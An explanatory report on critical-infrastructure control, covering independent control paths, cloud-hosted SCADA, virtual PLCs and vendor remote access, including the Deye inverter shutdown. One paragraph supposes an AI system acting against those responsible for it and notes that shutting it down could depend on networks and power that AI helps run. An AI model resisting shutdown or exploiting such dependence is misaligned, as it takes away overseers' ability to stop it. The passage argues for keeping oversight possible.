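# Cloud-hosted and vendor-managed industrial control, and whether operators keep an independent way to run critical infrastructure

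## How industrial control works and what makes a control path independent

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers and software that run physical equipment, such as pumps in a waterworks, breakers in a power grid, valves on a pipeline and machines on a factory floor. Engineers call them operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the information technology that handles an organization's email and accounts. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, every sector that the US government counts as critical infrastructure uses OT.

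Operators traditionally ran OT on networks with no link to the internet. Today, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, 2025), those networks connect to business systems, outside suppliers and cloud services (computers rented from a provider's data centres). Each connection adds something that may have to work before a command can reach a pump. This section uses one pump station to introduce the parts that determine whether an operator can still run the plant if enough outside services stop.

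### A pump and a water tower

A water tower is a raised tank whose height keeps up the pressure in a town's pipes. The pumps at the treatment plant run best at a steady rate, and the tank absorbs the difference between that rate and the town's changing demand through the day, as Crump explains in *When Infrastructure Gets Hacked* (2024).

Suppose the tank holds 30 feet of water when full. A sensor measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer beside the pumps that controls them. Water utilities often use a similar device, the remote terminal unit, for the same job. The PLC compares the reading with its set points, which are levels chosen by an operator. For example, the lead pump might start when the water falls to 24 feet. If the level keeps falling, as it might on a hot evening, a second pump starts at 20 feet. Both stop when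 the water reaches 29 feet. The sensor, controller and pumps form a control loop, which runs without anyone operating it.

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software sits above the control loop and lets operators monitor and control equipment across many sites. A SCADA server in the control centre collects readings from each PLC at fixed intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), stores them, raises alarms and displays the system's state on the operator's screen. The operator can start a pump or change a set point from the screen, for example to lower the tank's water level when seasonal demand is low, so that water does not sit long enough for its quality to decline. Additional software may forecast the next day's demand and propose a schedule that fills the tank while electricity is cheap.

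Engineers sort these layers into numbered levels using the Purdue model. The table applies the model to the water tower, using the version in joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies. The last column lists the guidance's examples of established and potential AI uses.

| Purdue level | In the water-tower example | Where AI may come in |
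|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC at the pump station | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA server and operator screens | Models that pick out early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Store of past readings, demand forecast, pump schedule | Maintenance predictions, recommendations to operators |
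| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, budgets, planning | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported data |

The levels classify components by function and don't specify their location. A SCADA server is on Level 2 whether it sits in the next room or in a rented data centre in another state, so a diagram of the levels can look the same after the server moves.

### Local control and supervisory control

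For an operator cut off from the outside world, the important boundary is between Levels 1 and 2. Levels 0 and 1 provide local control, which can keep running on its own. The University of Kentucky describes a typical arrangement in which the terminal unit at the pump station normally controls the pumps automatically and only reports to the control centre. Levels 2 and above provide supervisory control, which needs a network to connect the operator to equipment in many places. If that network is cut, the pumps keep cycling between 24 and 29 feet and the town still has water, but operators can no longer see the state of the equipment (loss of view) or command it (loss of control).

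Local control can still depend on a communication link, because the tower may stand miles from the pumps. In the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), regulators from ten US states and Ontario advise sending the tank level to the pumps by telemetry wherever the pipes between them lose appreciable pressure. (The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists a 2022 edition as current.) Without telemetry, the PLC would have to infer the level from the pressure at the pump. Five feet of water adds only about 2 pounds per square inch, and friction losses in a long pipe can easily exceed that. If the telemetry link fails, the PLC still works but has no reliable level reading, so someone must have decided beforehand whether it should run the pumps on a timer, estimate the level from pressure, or stop the pumps.

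A PLC also acts on the last set point it received, even if it is wrong. In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn got into the SCADA system of Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, through a portal that gave the city remote access. By Crump's account, the intruders clicked around clumsily but changed a set point on one pump, which kept running after the tower was full. Nothing on Levels 0 and 1 had broken. The water overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff took the hacked machine offline and switched to manual operation, the city manager told CNN.

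Some processes can run on local control alone for longer than others. A water tank can go unattended for hours, but a power grid has to match generation to demand continuously. NIST describes a scenario in which a transmission company loses the microwave links that carry its SCADA traffic. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit could go offline, and the imbalance could spread into a wide blackout. The blackout could then stop water treatment plants whose own controls still worked.

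### What a command relies on

A control path is everything a command passes through or relies on, from its source to the machine that carries it out. When an operator stops a pump, the source is the operator, though it could be a scheduling program. The command needs SCADA software, a computer to run it, a sign-in service to check the operator's password, a network to the pump station, and the PLC and motor starter at the station. It also needs a trained person who understands what the screen shows and how stopping the pump will affect pressure across town.

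Operators who cannot log in cannot send commands, so the sign-in service is part of the control path. It is easy to overlook because the commands themselves don't pass through it. NIST recommends keeping OT accounts separate from those on the corporate network, and warns that designs that check every access request afresh could harm operations if a checking component became unavailable. A utility whose pump operators log in with their office email accounts depends on the email provider's sign-in service to control its pumps, possibly without anyone having chosen this.

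Finding such links takes deliberate work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) asks operators to record which other assets, including third parties, each asset depends on to function and which depend on it. A control path is the part of that record that traces a single command.

### What independence requires

A control path is independent of another if the two share no component, supplier or service whose failure would stop both. Two paths that control the same pump both depend on it, so no arrangement of screens and networks protects against a broken pump. Water utilities deal with that risk separately by installing at least two pumps.

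Two operator screens in a control room share one control path if both get their data from the same SCADA server. The second screen can seem like a backup because the operator can use it if the first fails, but the operator loses both if the server stops.

If the utility adds a second server, it removes one shared link but may leave several others. Both servers may be virtual machines (software-defined computers) on the same physical hardware. They may run the same SCADA software, receive the same supplier update on the same night, and use the same sign-in service to check passwords. UK NCSC describes the usual arrangement for an important regional SCADA platform as a high-availability pair, in which a standby takes over when the main system fails. This works well for hardware failures and routine maintenance. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. When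 the two systems are copies, a flaw that lets an attacker into one is also present in the other. Even a rare fault in a shared link can cancel most of the benefit of duplicating everything else.

Engineers already hold safety instrumented systems to a similar standard. Such a system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings a refinery or chemical process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. NIST describes these systems as often independent of normal control, so that a control failure does not impair the safety function. Historically, they were physically separate and had no network connection. Some newer designs combine safety and control, sometimes in a single device from one vendor, and the benefit is mostly easier data exchange. These designs must still meet the same safety standard, but safety and control equipment now overlap more.

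Muleshoe had a cruder independent path, though only for monitoring. A resident noticed water spilling from the tower and reported it. The 2012 water works standards call for overflow pipes whose discharge is visible, so a person can spot an overflow without relying on the SCADA server. An overflow alarm, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Section 604.1320 Level Controls* requires, is faster, but if it reaches staff only through the hacked server, it fails too.

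### Four kinds of fallback

A fallback is the way an operator keeps equipment running, or stops it safely, when the normal control path fails. The four main kinds survive different failures.

Local automatic control is the cheapest control path because it is already installed. The PLC keeps running on its last set points and needs only power, sensor readings and sound logic. However, it cannot adapt to events its designer did not foresee. If a main bursts across town, for example, the water level falls and the PLC runs the pumps harder, which feeds the leak.

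A second control centre lets operators monitor and control the system if fire, flood or a power cut disables the main site. Its protection against other failures depends on what the two sites share. In NIST's example of a SCADA layout, a backup centre is available in case the primary malfunctions, but the corporate network can reach every control centre over the same wide-area network, so a problem that starts in the corporate network could spread to both.

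To run a pump station manually on site, someone drives there, turns a switch from remote to local, starts the pump and reads the pressure off a gauge on the pipe. Utilities design for this. For example, the signal list in the City of Seattle's *SCADA Data/Instrumentation Gap Analysis and Standard* (2016) includes a "local-off-remote" switch on its remotely controlled valves, and the switch reports its position to the control system. A switch wired straight to the motor starter lets a person run the pump without a computer, but one that only makes the PLC ignore remote commands leaves the PLC in the control path. The same problem can affect a whole plant. The 2012 standards require that the control system of a treatment plant that runs unattended be capable of manual operation of all equipment. A button on the control system's screen would seem to meet that requirement, but it depends on the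 system that may have failed.

Manual operation also requires enough people who know how to do it. After 37,000 attempts to log into its firewall in four days, Hale Center, a Texas town of about 2,000, "unplugged" its system and ran it by hand, the city manager said in an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2024). That is feasible with a handful of sites, but a utility with sixty unstaffed sites and eight field workers would have to choose which ones to keep running.

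A safe shutdown stops service to protect people and equipment. The 2012 standards require unattended plants to shut down automatically on any major alarm and forbid them to restart automatically. They also require enough stored water to meet demand during the shutdown, and for systems without fire protection they set the normal minimum at one average day's use. A water works can therefore stop for some hours with few customers noticing. A power grid has no comparable storage, so its customers lose power in a safe shutdown.

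These limits matter more as the planned outage gets longer. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify and asked operators to prepare to run without reliable telecommunications, internet access, vendors or service providers, TechInformed reports. The agency advises planning for isolated operation lasting "weeks to months" and practising the change to manual in case isolation fails, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A day of stored water would cover little of that time, and set points left unchanged for a month will probably no longer match demand. An operator would need local control, visiting staff and a way to supervise the system without outside help.

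None of the four is automatically an AI-free fallback, meaning one that needs no machine-learning model to monitor the process, make decisions or carry them out. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models, so local control qualifies only if its ordinary logic works with the model switched off. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to build in a way to return from any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They also warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff would need. A fallback can therefore deteriorate even while all its equipment stays in good order.

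Independent control paths also matter to people concerned with AI risk. If an AI system began to act against the wishes of those responsible for it, they might need to switch it off quickly, perhaps in many data centres at once. The shutdown command would depend on someone with the authority to give it, a sign-in service, a telephone or data network, staff at the data centres, and electricity for all of them. Where AI software or the companies that host it help to run those networks and that power supply, the command relies on what it is supposed to stop. This circular dependence also works the other way round. A successful shutdown could take down SCADA servers and sign-in services on the same hosts, for instance where AI and grid control share data centres. A government whose water and power cannot run without those hosts would face far more disruption from switching them off, and so might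 wait longer to do it, than one whose pump stations and substations can carry on alone.

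## How supervisory control moves onto virtual machines and into the cloud

Whether a pump station or wind farm can keep running on its own depends on how much of its control software still runs nearby. Virtualization lets a SCADA server run as a virtual machine, managed by a program called a hypervisor, so it no longer needs its own computer. Cloud hosting moves these virtual machines to a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. A utility can virtualize everything and keep it all in its own building, but virtualizing makes a later move to the cloud easier because a virtual machine is stored as files that can easily be copied onto a provider's hardware.

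An operator can also rent the finished application, an arrangement called software as a service. The supplier runs the servers or rents them from a cloud provider, and the operator needs only a browser and an account.

### Data archives and analytics

Industrial sites commonly keep a historian, a database of past readings that engineers search to find out why a pump tripped or which bearing is wearing out. A gateway can send copies of those readings to a data centre for analysis while every control function stays on site. If the link drops, the pumps run as before, but the engineers lose access to their charts.

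This holds only if nothing can travel back. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) describes a monitoring design for substations in which an on-site program pushes logs out through an encrypted tunnel, and a change to the cloud dashboard has no network route to the equipment. Software enforces that rule, whereas a data diode enforces it physically because it has no working fibre in the inward direction. *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes a factory design that gives the cloud a live copy of production data to analyse. The on-site system keeps the authoritative record of which job is running and the state of the line, so control continues when the outside link fails. The fast safety interlocks stay in the PLC.

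The archive can still become part of the control path. *Digitale autonomie binnen de energie-intensieve industrie* (Hubert, 2026), a study of Dutch heavy industry for the innovation body Energy Innovation NL, describes cloud dashboards that show operators far more than the plant's own screens do. Companies doubted whether staff who had grown used to these dashboards could manage an emergency without them. Some of this software also proposes better settings, and if a plant applies those automatically, it is partly controlled from the cloud.

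Suppliers also push customers toward the cloud. One maker of vibration sensors sells them at very low prices on condition that its cloud processes all the data. Stewart, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Enhancing Cloud Cybersecurity*, an Idaho National Laboratory white paper, that a vendor's web portal is sometimes the only place to see a device's data, and that some vendors may void a warranty if the customer cuts the connection. NCSC New Zealand (2025) reports that some industrial devices need a public cloud connection to function.

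### Operator screens and SCADA servers

Moving the SCADA server changes more, because operators see alarms and send commands through it. The server is often virtualized on site first. Accenture and Fraunhofer FIT's *Transformation Journey Towards Software-Defined Power Systems Operations* describes rack-mounted virtualized servers replacing basic field PCs at remote, harsh sites. IT staff may not know these sites, and OT staff may not know the virtualization software, so updates arrive late and maintenance is inconsistent between sites.

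When the server moves to a provider's data centre, the sensors, the PLCs and a communications gateway stay on site. The once isolated system now has an internet connection, so its security boundaries and access controls have to change. *How industrial control systems can be secure in the cloud*, published by the security company Darktrace during the pandemic, describes a complete move, with the applications and historian in the cloud and the PLCs sending data to them directly. In that design, a technician who drove out during an outage would find no screen showing the whole plant unless the utility had kept one.

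### Whole control centres

A control centre combines SCADA with forecasting, dispatch and the staff who watch over many sites. Wind and solar companies have gone furthest in moving theirs to the cloud. Tom Alrich, who has long written about the security standards of NERC, which sets North American grid reliability rules, explains why in Energy Central's *The second most important "cloud CIP" problem*. A traditional utility's control centre has satellite-synchronized clocks and serial connections to substations, which would be hard to reproduce in a data centre. A wind and solar control centre has fewer such real-time dependencies, and its owner is probably used to cloud software.

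Each wind farm keeps only a plant controller, the turbines' own controls and the protective relays that open breakers on a fault. The staff can work from anywhere with a connection. Lew Folkerth, an engineer at the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst and a member of the team drafting NERC's cloud rules, confirmed the trend to a grid workshop in March 2026. According to his *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Update* (2026), some smaller generation operators already run cloud-based control centres and are growing past 1,500 MW, the size at which stricter security rules apply.

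### PLCs as software

A PLC reads its inputs, runs its logic and sets its outputs in a fixed cycle. Variation in timing from one cycle to the next, called jitter, can make a machine shake or stall. A virtual PLC is a program on a server that runs the same kind of logic. According to the review in *Cloud-Fog Automation* (2025), it can match a physical PLC's speed, but its network software may cause random delays, and it still needs an interface to the modules wired to the machine.

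Measurements suggest that the shared server causes more jitter than the software. *Potential gains of communication-compute-control co-design based performance optimization methods in cyber-physical systems* (2025) reports 36.6 microseconds of jitter for an ordinary hardware PLC and 23.4 microseconds for a Siemens software PLC on purpose-built hardware. On ordinary Dell servers under a hypervisor, the software PLC's jitter rose to about 280 microseconds, and in one configuration it ran unstably. The tests used a 2010 version of the Siemens product, so current versions may do better.

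Control takes far longer over wider networks. *Sugar Shack 4.0* (2025) cites an experiment in which a controller split into networked services ran a motor. Each round of measuring, calculating and acting took 189.6 milliseconds on average, but the slowest took 354.5 milliseconds, longer than the 300-millisecond cycle allowed.

Carmakers have nevertheless started to adopt virtual PLCs. Audi is introducing them in the body shop at its Böllinger Höfe plant in Neckarsulm, Germany, and describes them as the first in manufacturing to include a safety function. They run on a platform named Edge Cloud 4 Production, where "edge" means that the computing happens close to the machines, not on a rented server in another country. Audi is using the Simatic S7-1500V, which Siemens presents as its first entirely virtual controller. After a laboratory test, Audi chose the e-tron GT line for the first installation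 because small-series production suited an experiment.

The local control layer matters more for fallback than the others because it keeps running when the SCADA server is lost. But if forty machines take their logic from one cluster of servers, a hypervisor fault or a bad update can stop all forty.

### Four arrangements

In March 2024, the UK's NCSC published the first guidance from a national cyber security agency specifically on cloud-hosted SCADA. A NERC subcommittee's white paper, *BES Operations in the Cloud* (2023), had covered cloud use in the bulk electric system six months earlier. The NCSC took no position on whether operators should move to the cloud. It asked them to decide how they would use it, from analysing copied readings to running all telemetry and control there, because each use needs different protection. Industrial Cyber's *UK's NCSC guides migrating SCADA systems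 to cloud for OT organizations* is the fullest account of the guidance.

The table compares four arrangements in which commands are at stake. The third column assumes that the plant's local controllers are sound.

| Arrangement | Where supervisory control runs | If the site loses its outside link | A fault that could stop supervision at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site virtual machines | The operator's own servers | Control continues if sign-in is local too | Hypervisor fault or bad update |
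| Cloud as standby | On site, with a copy ready to start in the cloud | Control continues without a standby | Loss of the main centre when the standby has never had a proper test |
| On-site control managed from a cloud | On site, with updates, settings and accounts coming from the cloud | Control continues on the last settings, but new sign-ins may fail | Wrong setting or update sent to all sites |
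| Control wholly in a cloud | The provider's data centre | Loss of view and control, with equipment on its last set-points | Outage at the provider or the sign-in service |

Of the ways to use the cloud, keeping a standby copy of the control system there has the strongest case for improving safety, because the copy would survive a fire or missile that destroyed the main control centre. NERC's drafting team noted in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services Drafting Team Meeting* (2024) that Ukraine's experience suggested cloud backups could shorten recovery. The copy still needs working connections to every pump station or substation, so the UK NCSC advised operators to automate those connections as part of the recovery plan and to test the standby periodically.

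On-site control managed from a cloud is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, because everything that moves equipment is in the building. Its dependence on the cloud shows when someone needs to log in, restart a server or replace a failed one. A Dutch company that Hubert interviewed learned this when it switched off Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud sign-in service, as an exercise. Nobody could get into anything, and the company now keeps its emergency plans in paper binders.

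The UK NCSC told operators whose control systems depend on the cloud to prepare "break-glass" recovery, an emergency procedure for regaining local control when the cloud or the link to it fails. It also asked who owns the master account. If one contractor owns it for several utilities, an intruder who breaks into the contractor may reach all of them.

The agency does not appear to have revised this guidance. Its closest later publication is *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in January 2026 with partner agencies from countries including the United States, Australia and Germany. That document covers all kinds of OT connections, and the last of its eight principles is to establish an isolation plan.

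### A set-point from a cloud control centre

Suppose an operator has four wind and solar sites, each running at its full output of 400 MW, for a total of 1,600 MW. A transmission line overloads, and the grid operator asks for a cut to 1,200 MW. An engineer enters a new set-point of 300 MW for each site into a cloud-hosted control centre.

| Hop | What normally happens | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
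| Sign-in service | Checks the engineer's password and second factor | Open sessions may last a while, but nobody else can get in |
| Engineer's connection to the cloud | Carries the request to the data centre | The engineer or a colleague can connect from another place |
| SCADA application in the data centre | Records the request and sends a command to each site | All four sites lose supervision together |
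| Link from the cloud to a site's gateway | Delivers "300 MW" | That site keeps its old set-point and the others obey |
| Plant controller on site | Divides 300 MW among turbines or inverters | The site needs a technician, wherever the SCADA runs |
| Return reading | Shows the engineer the new output | Output may have changed without the engineer knowing |

The delay added by the cloud is tolerable for a planned cut in output. The nearest published figure is for electric-vehicle chargers. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) puts the round trip between a charger and the cloud at 200 to 800 milliseconds on a good network. If the control centre collects readings every 5 seconds, the shorter of NIST's two example intervals, the engineer would see the equipment's first response within about six seconds, with the cloud adding less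 than one second. Acceptable delays for grid applications range from 12 milliseconds to some minutes, according to *Quantum Technologies and Edge Devices in Electrical Grids* (2026), and a planned cut belongs near the slow end.

Protection has to act too quickly to run from the cloud. IEC 61850-5, the standard for substation communication, allows less than 20 milliseconds for fast automatic actions and less than 3 for safety trips. Even the best cloud round trip, at 200 milliseconds, takes more than 60 times as long as a safety trip allows. The relays have to stay on site, so losing the cloud does not leave the equipment unprotected.

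If the link to one site drops just before the command arrives, three sites fall to 300 MW and the fourth stays at 400 MW, for a total of 1,300 MW. The engineer sees that one site has not responded and lowers the other three to about 267 MW each, which brings the total back to 1,200 MW.

If the data centre fails instead, nobody can compensate. All four sites stay at 400 MW, and the grid operator has 400 MW more than the line can take and may have to disconnect a whole site. If the failure comes after the commands have arrived, the sites stay at 300 MW each even once the line is back in service and the grid could use the power.

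The effect of an outage depends heavily on how engineers have set each plant controller to respond when it receives no signal from the control centre. It might hold its last set-point, move to a preset output or shut down. Shutting down may be sensible for one wind farm, but if four farms share one cloud and the same shutdown timer, a software outage removes 1,200 MW within moments, which the rest of the grid must replace.

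Rough arithmetic shows how often this might happen. The charger paper multiplies the availability of the cloud (99.9%), the network (92%) and the device on site (99.7%) to get 91.6% overall. The researchers measured the network figure, the lowest of the three, in difficult places such as underground car parks. A wind farm with a 99.9% link would lose contact for about 17 hours a year. For almost nine of those hours, the cloud would be down and all four farms would lose contact together. These calculations assume that failures are independent, which the paper calls optimistic.

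To keep an independent control path, this operator would need a way to reach the plant controllers that avoids the cloud and its sign-in service. That could be a separate connection from a small on-site server, or technicians near each farm whom the grid operator can phone and who have authority to act.

### Why operators move

Suppliers are driving much of the move to the cloud. Alrich reports in Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud* that someone at a major software company told him developers can no longer make money on products sold only for on-site use. Dutch companies told Hubert that software for tracking equipment and stock that they can run on their own servers is now almost impossible to buy, or is expensive and complicated. Even very large firms felt they had little influence over suppliers.

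Security tools are a second attraction of the cloud, because the cloud versions are often better. A service that monitors thousands of customers can apply what it learns from an attack on one of them to the rest within minutes. Alrich recounts a conversation around 2017 with an auditor who had to make a large utility give up such a service because the utility could not document compliance with NERC's rules. The on-site replacement was weaker, and the auditor said it "broke his heart". Folkerth reports that on-site software for detecting intrusions on individual computers is also becoming less capable and more expensive than the cloud version.

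Providers also offer copies of a system in distant data centres, which few small utilities could build themselves. Stewart and colleagues cite this benefit along with cost, since a small utility can rent computing services that it lacks the staff to run. They add that poorly managed cloud use can raise costs. Alrich thinks savings are the main reason the wind and solar control centres use the cloud, though he has no statistics. In the Netherlands, Hubert found that boards and shareholders were pressing plants to adopt AI in the hope of becoming more efficient, and nearly all the AI on offer runs in a cloud.

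### Whether staying off the cloud is riskier

In *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services*, Holmquest and Folkerth argue that these pressures make staying off the cloud a safety risk. Both work for regional bodies that oversee grid reliability, not for cloud vendors. They expect suppliers to issue end-of-life notices for on-site systems and then reduce or stop support and security patches, so an operator that refuses to move would eventually run the grid on software that no longer gets fixed. Some utilities had already seen important new features appear only in cloud versions.

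The argument is convincing for security monitoring and other tools outside the control path. A utility whose monitoring service fails for a day loses some visibility, but it can still operate its breakers and pumps. Standby copies of the control system also benefit from cloud hosting, since the main system does not rely on them.

The argument is much weaker for control itself. An operator can reduce the danger of old software on an isolated network by isolating it further or replacing it on its own schedule, and a breakdown there affects one utility. In *What lessons can the NERC community learn from the AWS outages?*, Alrich describes a case in which many power producers monitor the grid through one cloud application and all lose sight of it at once when the application fails. If a sudden imbalance then required some of them to disconnect, they might not know. This concession carries some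 weight because Alrich wants NERC's rules to allow more cloud use. He would still keep the systems in substations and fossil-fuel plants out of the cloud, and he sees no good way to write a rule against shared outages short of a ban.

People in the industry seem to rate the two dangers about equally. In a survey by Texas RE (2026), the reliability body for Texas, the 88 responses ranked end-of-life systems seventh and compromise of cloud environments eighth among emerging security risks, with supply chains and ransomware at the top. The cloud item covers break-ins, so an operator worried about outages might rank it differently.

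Ending a product's life is also a business decision by the supplier, and customers can sometimes change it. Several suppliers in Hubert's interviews sell products that run either in a cloud or on the customer's own servers, and one regional group of companies had won some concessions by bargaining together. A utility that accepts the case for cloud hosting can still require in its contract a way to run the plant on site.

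### How far the move has gone

Headline survey figures exaggerate how far industrial control has moved to the cloud. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which only 17% reported no cloud use. But the question covered office networks as well as operational technology, so a factory with cloud email would count as a cloud user. Only 13% had fully integrated monitoring of their cloud systems, which casts some doubt on the claim that moving to the cloud improves security.

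Cloud control is still rare in the US grid. Alrich counted "a handful" of cloud-based control centres in late 2025, all in the category with the lightest rules. Operators of larger systems, he wrote on Energy Central, were "hardly using the cloud at all" for OT, mostly because they could not show compliance with standards written for on-premises equipment. According to NERC's January 2026 roadmap, which Folkerth quotes, the growth is in data analysis, AI, security tools, local distribution grids and the controls for solar, batteries and similar sources. Because new capacity is often wind or solar, cloud-based centres could come to control a sizeable share of generation even if no existing utility moves its control room to the cloud.

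The Dutch evidence is more detailed but rests on six interviews with companies in chemicals, ports, waste processing and other industries, all promised anonymity. Hubert also drew on earlier talks with the electricity sector. The answers agreed closely, and he sorts them into three rings. In the inner ring, local computers still control the valves and pumps and barely depend on the cloud. In the middle ring, sensors, dashboards and analysis depend largely on American clouds. The outer ring of logistics, staff scheduling and equipment tracking depends on them completely, often on several at once, so the failure of one is enough to stop it.

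The six companies ranked their dependencies by how soon a failure would disrupt operations. A refinery pump can't stop even for a second, while losing monitoring becomes a problem over hours or days. Eventually production halts because nobody knows where to send the product. At two of the companies, a cloud outage causes traffic jams almost at once because lorries can no longer load or unload. Only one company had a long-term plan for losing access to American cloud services.

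Control of renewable energy has moved further into the cloud in the Netherlands too. *Dutch energy sector, we have a cloud problem*, by the volunteer security researchers of DIVD, reports that operators often both monitor and control industrial wind and solar installations through central cloud platforms.

Any count of this kind probably misses some dependence on the cloud. Hubert found that suppliers don't always disclose which cloud their service runs on, and that they can quietly move it from a European host to an American or Chinese one. A plant may also depend on a cloud through a sensor, even if its manager has never signed a cloud contract.

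## How suppliers stay connected to the equipment they sell

The maker of a turbine, a battery or a pump drive often keeps a connection to the machine after selling it, so an operator can keep its SCADA server in its own building and still depend on a company on another continent. Vendor remote access is any link through which a supplier can view, change, update or command a customer's equipment from elsewhere. An operator loses little by refusing some of these links, but a supplier can use others to stop the machine.

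The maker of a solar inverter may have every kind of link to it at once. The inverter converts direct current from panels and batteries into the alternating current used by the grid, and its software decides how much power to send out and when to disconnect. Europe had about 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, 65% of it on roofs, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe. A rooftop system has no control room, and its inverter usually reports to the maker's cloud over the building's internet connection. The owner, the installer and any energy company that trades the power all reach the inverter through that cloud, with whatever permissions the maker gives them.

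| Connection | Who starts it | What it can change | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support session on request | The operator, by asking for help | Settings and control logic while the session lasts | Equipment runs on, but repairs take longer |
| Constant monitoring | The device, which reports at set intervals | Nothing in itself, though the same link often carries commands | Equipment runs on, but the owner may lose the app and some warranty cover |
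| Software and firmware updates | Usually the supplier | Anything the software governs | Equipment runs on the old version, if the device lets the owner refuse |
| Licence checks | The device or the supplier's server | Whether the equipment works at all | Equipment may stop |
| Direct commands to a whole fleet | The supplier, or a company it lets in | Output, on-off state and grid settings of many thousands of units | The owner has to cut the link |

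### Support sessions and constant monitoring

At solar farms above 1,000 kW, inverter makers usually lose direct access once the site has passed its start-up tests. The operator's SCADA system checks the commands going in and out. If an inverter malfunctions, the operator can give the maker's engineer access over an encrypted connection only during the repair, and the plant still runs if the operator declines.

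Remote access that is meant to be granted only on request may in practice be permanent, because a password that is never changed still works after the session ends. When DNV assessed solar sites, it found default usernames and passwords at plants of every size, and large sites often had no barriers between parts of the network.

In small systems, the inverter sends readings to its maker all day, so the maker always has remote access. DNV assumed that anyone with remote access to an inverter could also start and stop it, change its settings and replace its software, because its assessors kept finding weak access controls. Many brands do restrict what each user can do, although no regulation requires them to.

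An owner can refuse monitoring by disconnecting the inverter from the home network, and the panels will keep producing power. But the owner loses the phone app, and some makers limit the warranty on unconnected systems. Partly for these reasons, DNV thinks more than 90% of small systems are online, though it used a cautious 70% in its calculations.

### Software and firmware updates

Firmware is the software built into a device, and whoever replaces it can change everything the device does, including by adding AI features. Updates can be hard for owners to refuse. The Chinese manufacturer Deye left a safety relay out of some of the small inverters it sold for balcony solar panels, which put them in breach of a German grid standard. It offered a free external relay box and issued firmware that required it. Some German owners skipped the box and blocked Deye's update servers in their routers.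 heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that a later update came from other addresses, installed itself anyway and stopped their inverters from feeding in power until they fitted the relay.

Deye was enforcing a safety requirement that the owners' equipment did not meet. The owners' block failed because it covered only the network addresses they knew about. Cutting the connection completely would have worked, unless the device had another one.

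In May 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. The evidence is thin because it came from two unnamed people who would not identify the makers or say how many devices they had found, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the discoveries. DNV, which has tested inverters for back doors, reports no direct evidence of deliberate ones. It adds that makers commonly fit a cellular link to improve reliability and support, and may not document it well. A firewall on the owner's router cannot block traffic over that link, whatever the reason for installing it.

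SolarPower Europe describes harmful firmware updates that stay inactive until a particular date or grid condition. Ordinary security testing would probably miss them. Finding them would require a full review of the source code at every update, and manufacturers seldom agree to share the code.

A changed setting can lie dormant in the same way. European standards call for inverters to operate while the grid's frequency is between 47.5 and 51.5 hertz, with 50 as normal. If an update raised the lower limit to 49.9, an inverter might work normally for weeks and then disconnect at the next sharp dip, together with every other unit that had received the update. When two French nuclear plants tripped at the same moment in 2023, the frequency fell to about 49.88 hertz, which would have been low enough to disconnect them all.

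### Licence checks and the Deye shutdown

A licence check determines whether a device may run. It might confirm that the customer has paid a subscription, or that the maker sold this serial number in this country. The designer chooses what happens when the check fails or gets no answer, and the owner may not learn of that choice until the machine stops.

In mid-November 2024, owners of Deye inverters in the United States found that their systems had stopped working and displayed a message saying the inverters were not permitted in the US, the UK or Pakistan, with a contact for each country. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a German technology blogger's account, dates the start of the shutdown to 15 November. The shutdown arose from a dispute over sales rights. Deye builds inverters for Sol-Ark, an American company that had held the exclusive right to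 sell them in the US since 2018, and other firms had been selling Deye's own brand there.

Deye, quoted in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, denied having controlled the devices remotely. It said the inverters regularly check their own authorization and automatically display the message if the check fails. It called this a safety measure, because the units lacked certification to UL, the American safety standard. It said "a few inverters" were affected, all in the US.

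Other evidence does not fit this account well. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, wrote on 19 November that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which suggests a commercial motive as well as a safety one. Owners in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama also reported that their inverters had stopped working. Six months later, according to Utility Dive, anonymous sources told Reuters that someone had disabled inverters in the US and elsewhere from China, but they gave no technical detail.

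The accounts differ mainly on whether a person in China gave an order that week or a rule written earlier took effect. Either way, Deye's software stopped inverters that their owners had paid for, under conditions Deye set. BornCity understood a statement from Sol-Ark to mean that only Deye inverters with no internet connection would keep working. If that is right, either the check depended on Deye's servers or the lock came through them.

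Restoring power also required Deye's help. In an unconfirmed account, a reader of the blog described a house in Costa Rica that went 16 days without electricity or running water until Deye supplied an unlocking code. The household then needed Deye's help again to install the right firmware. Some of these inverters served off-grid homes with no other supply. Sol-Ark offered the owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year, but they still had to pay for a second inverter.

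### Direct commands to a whole fleet

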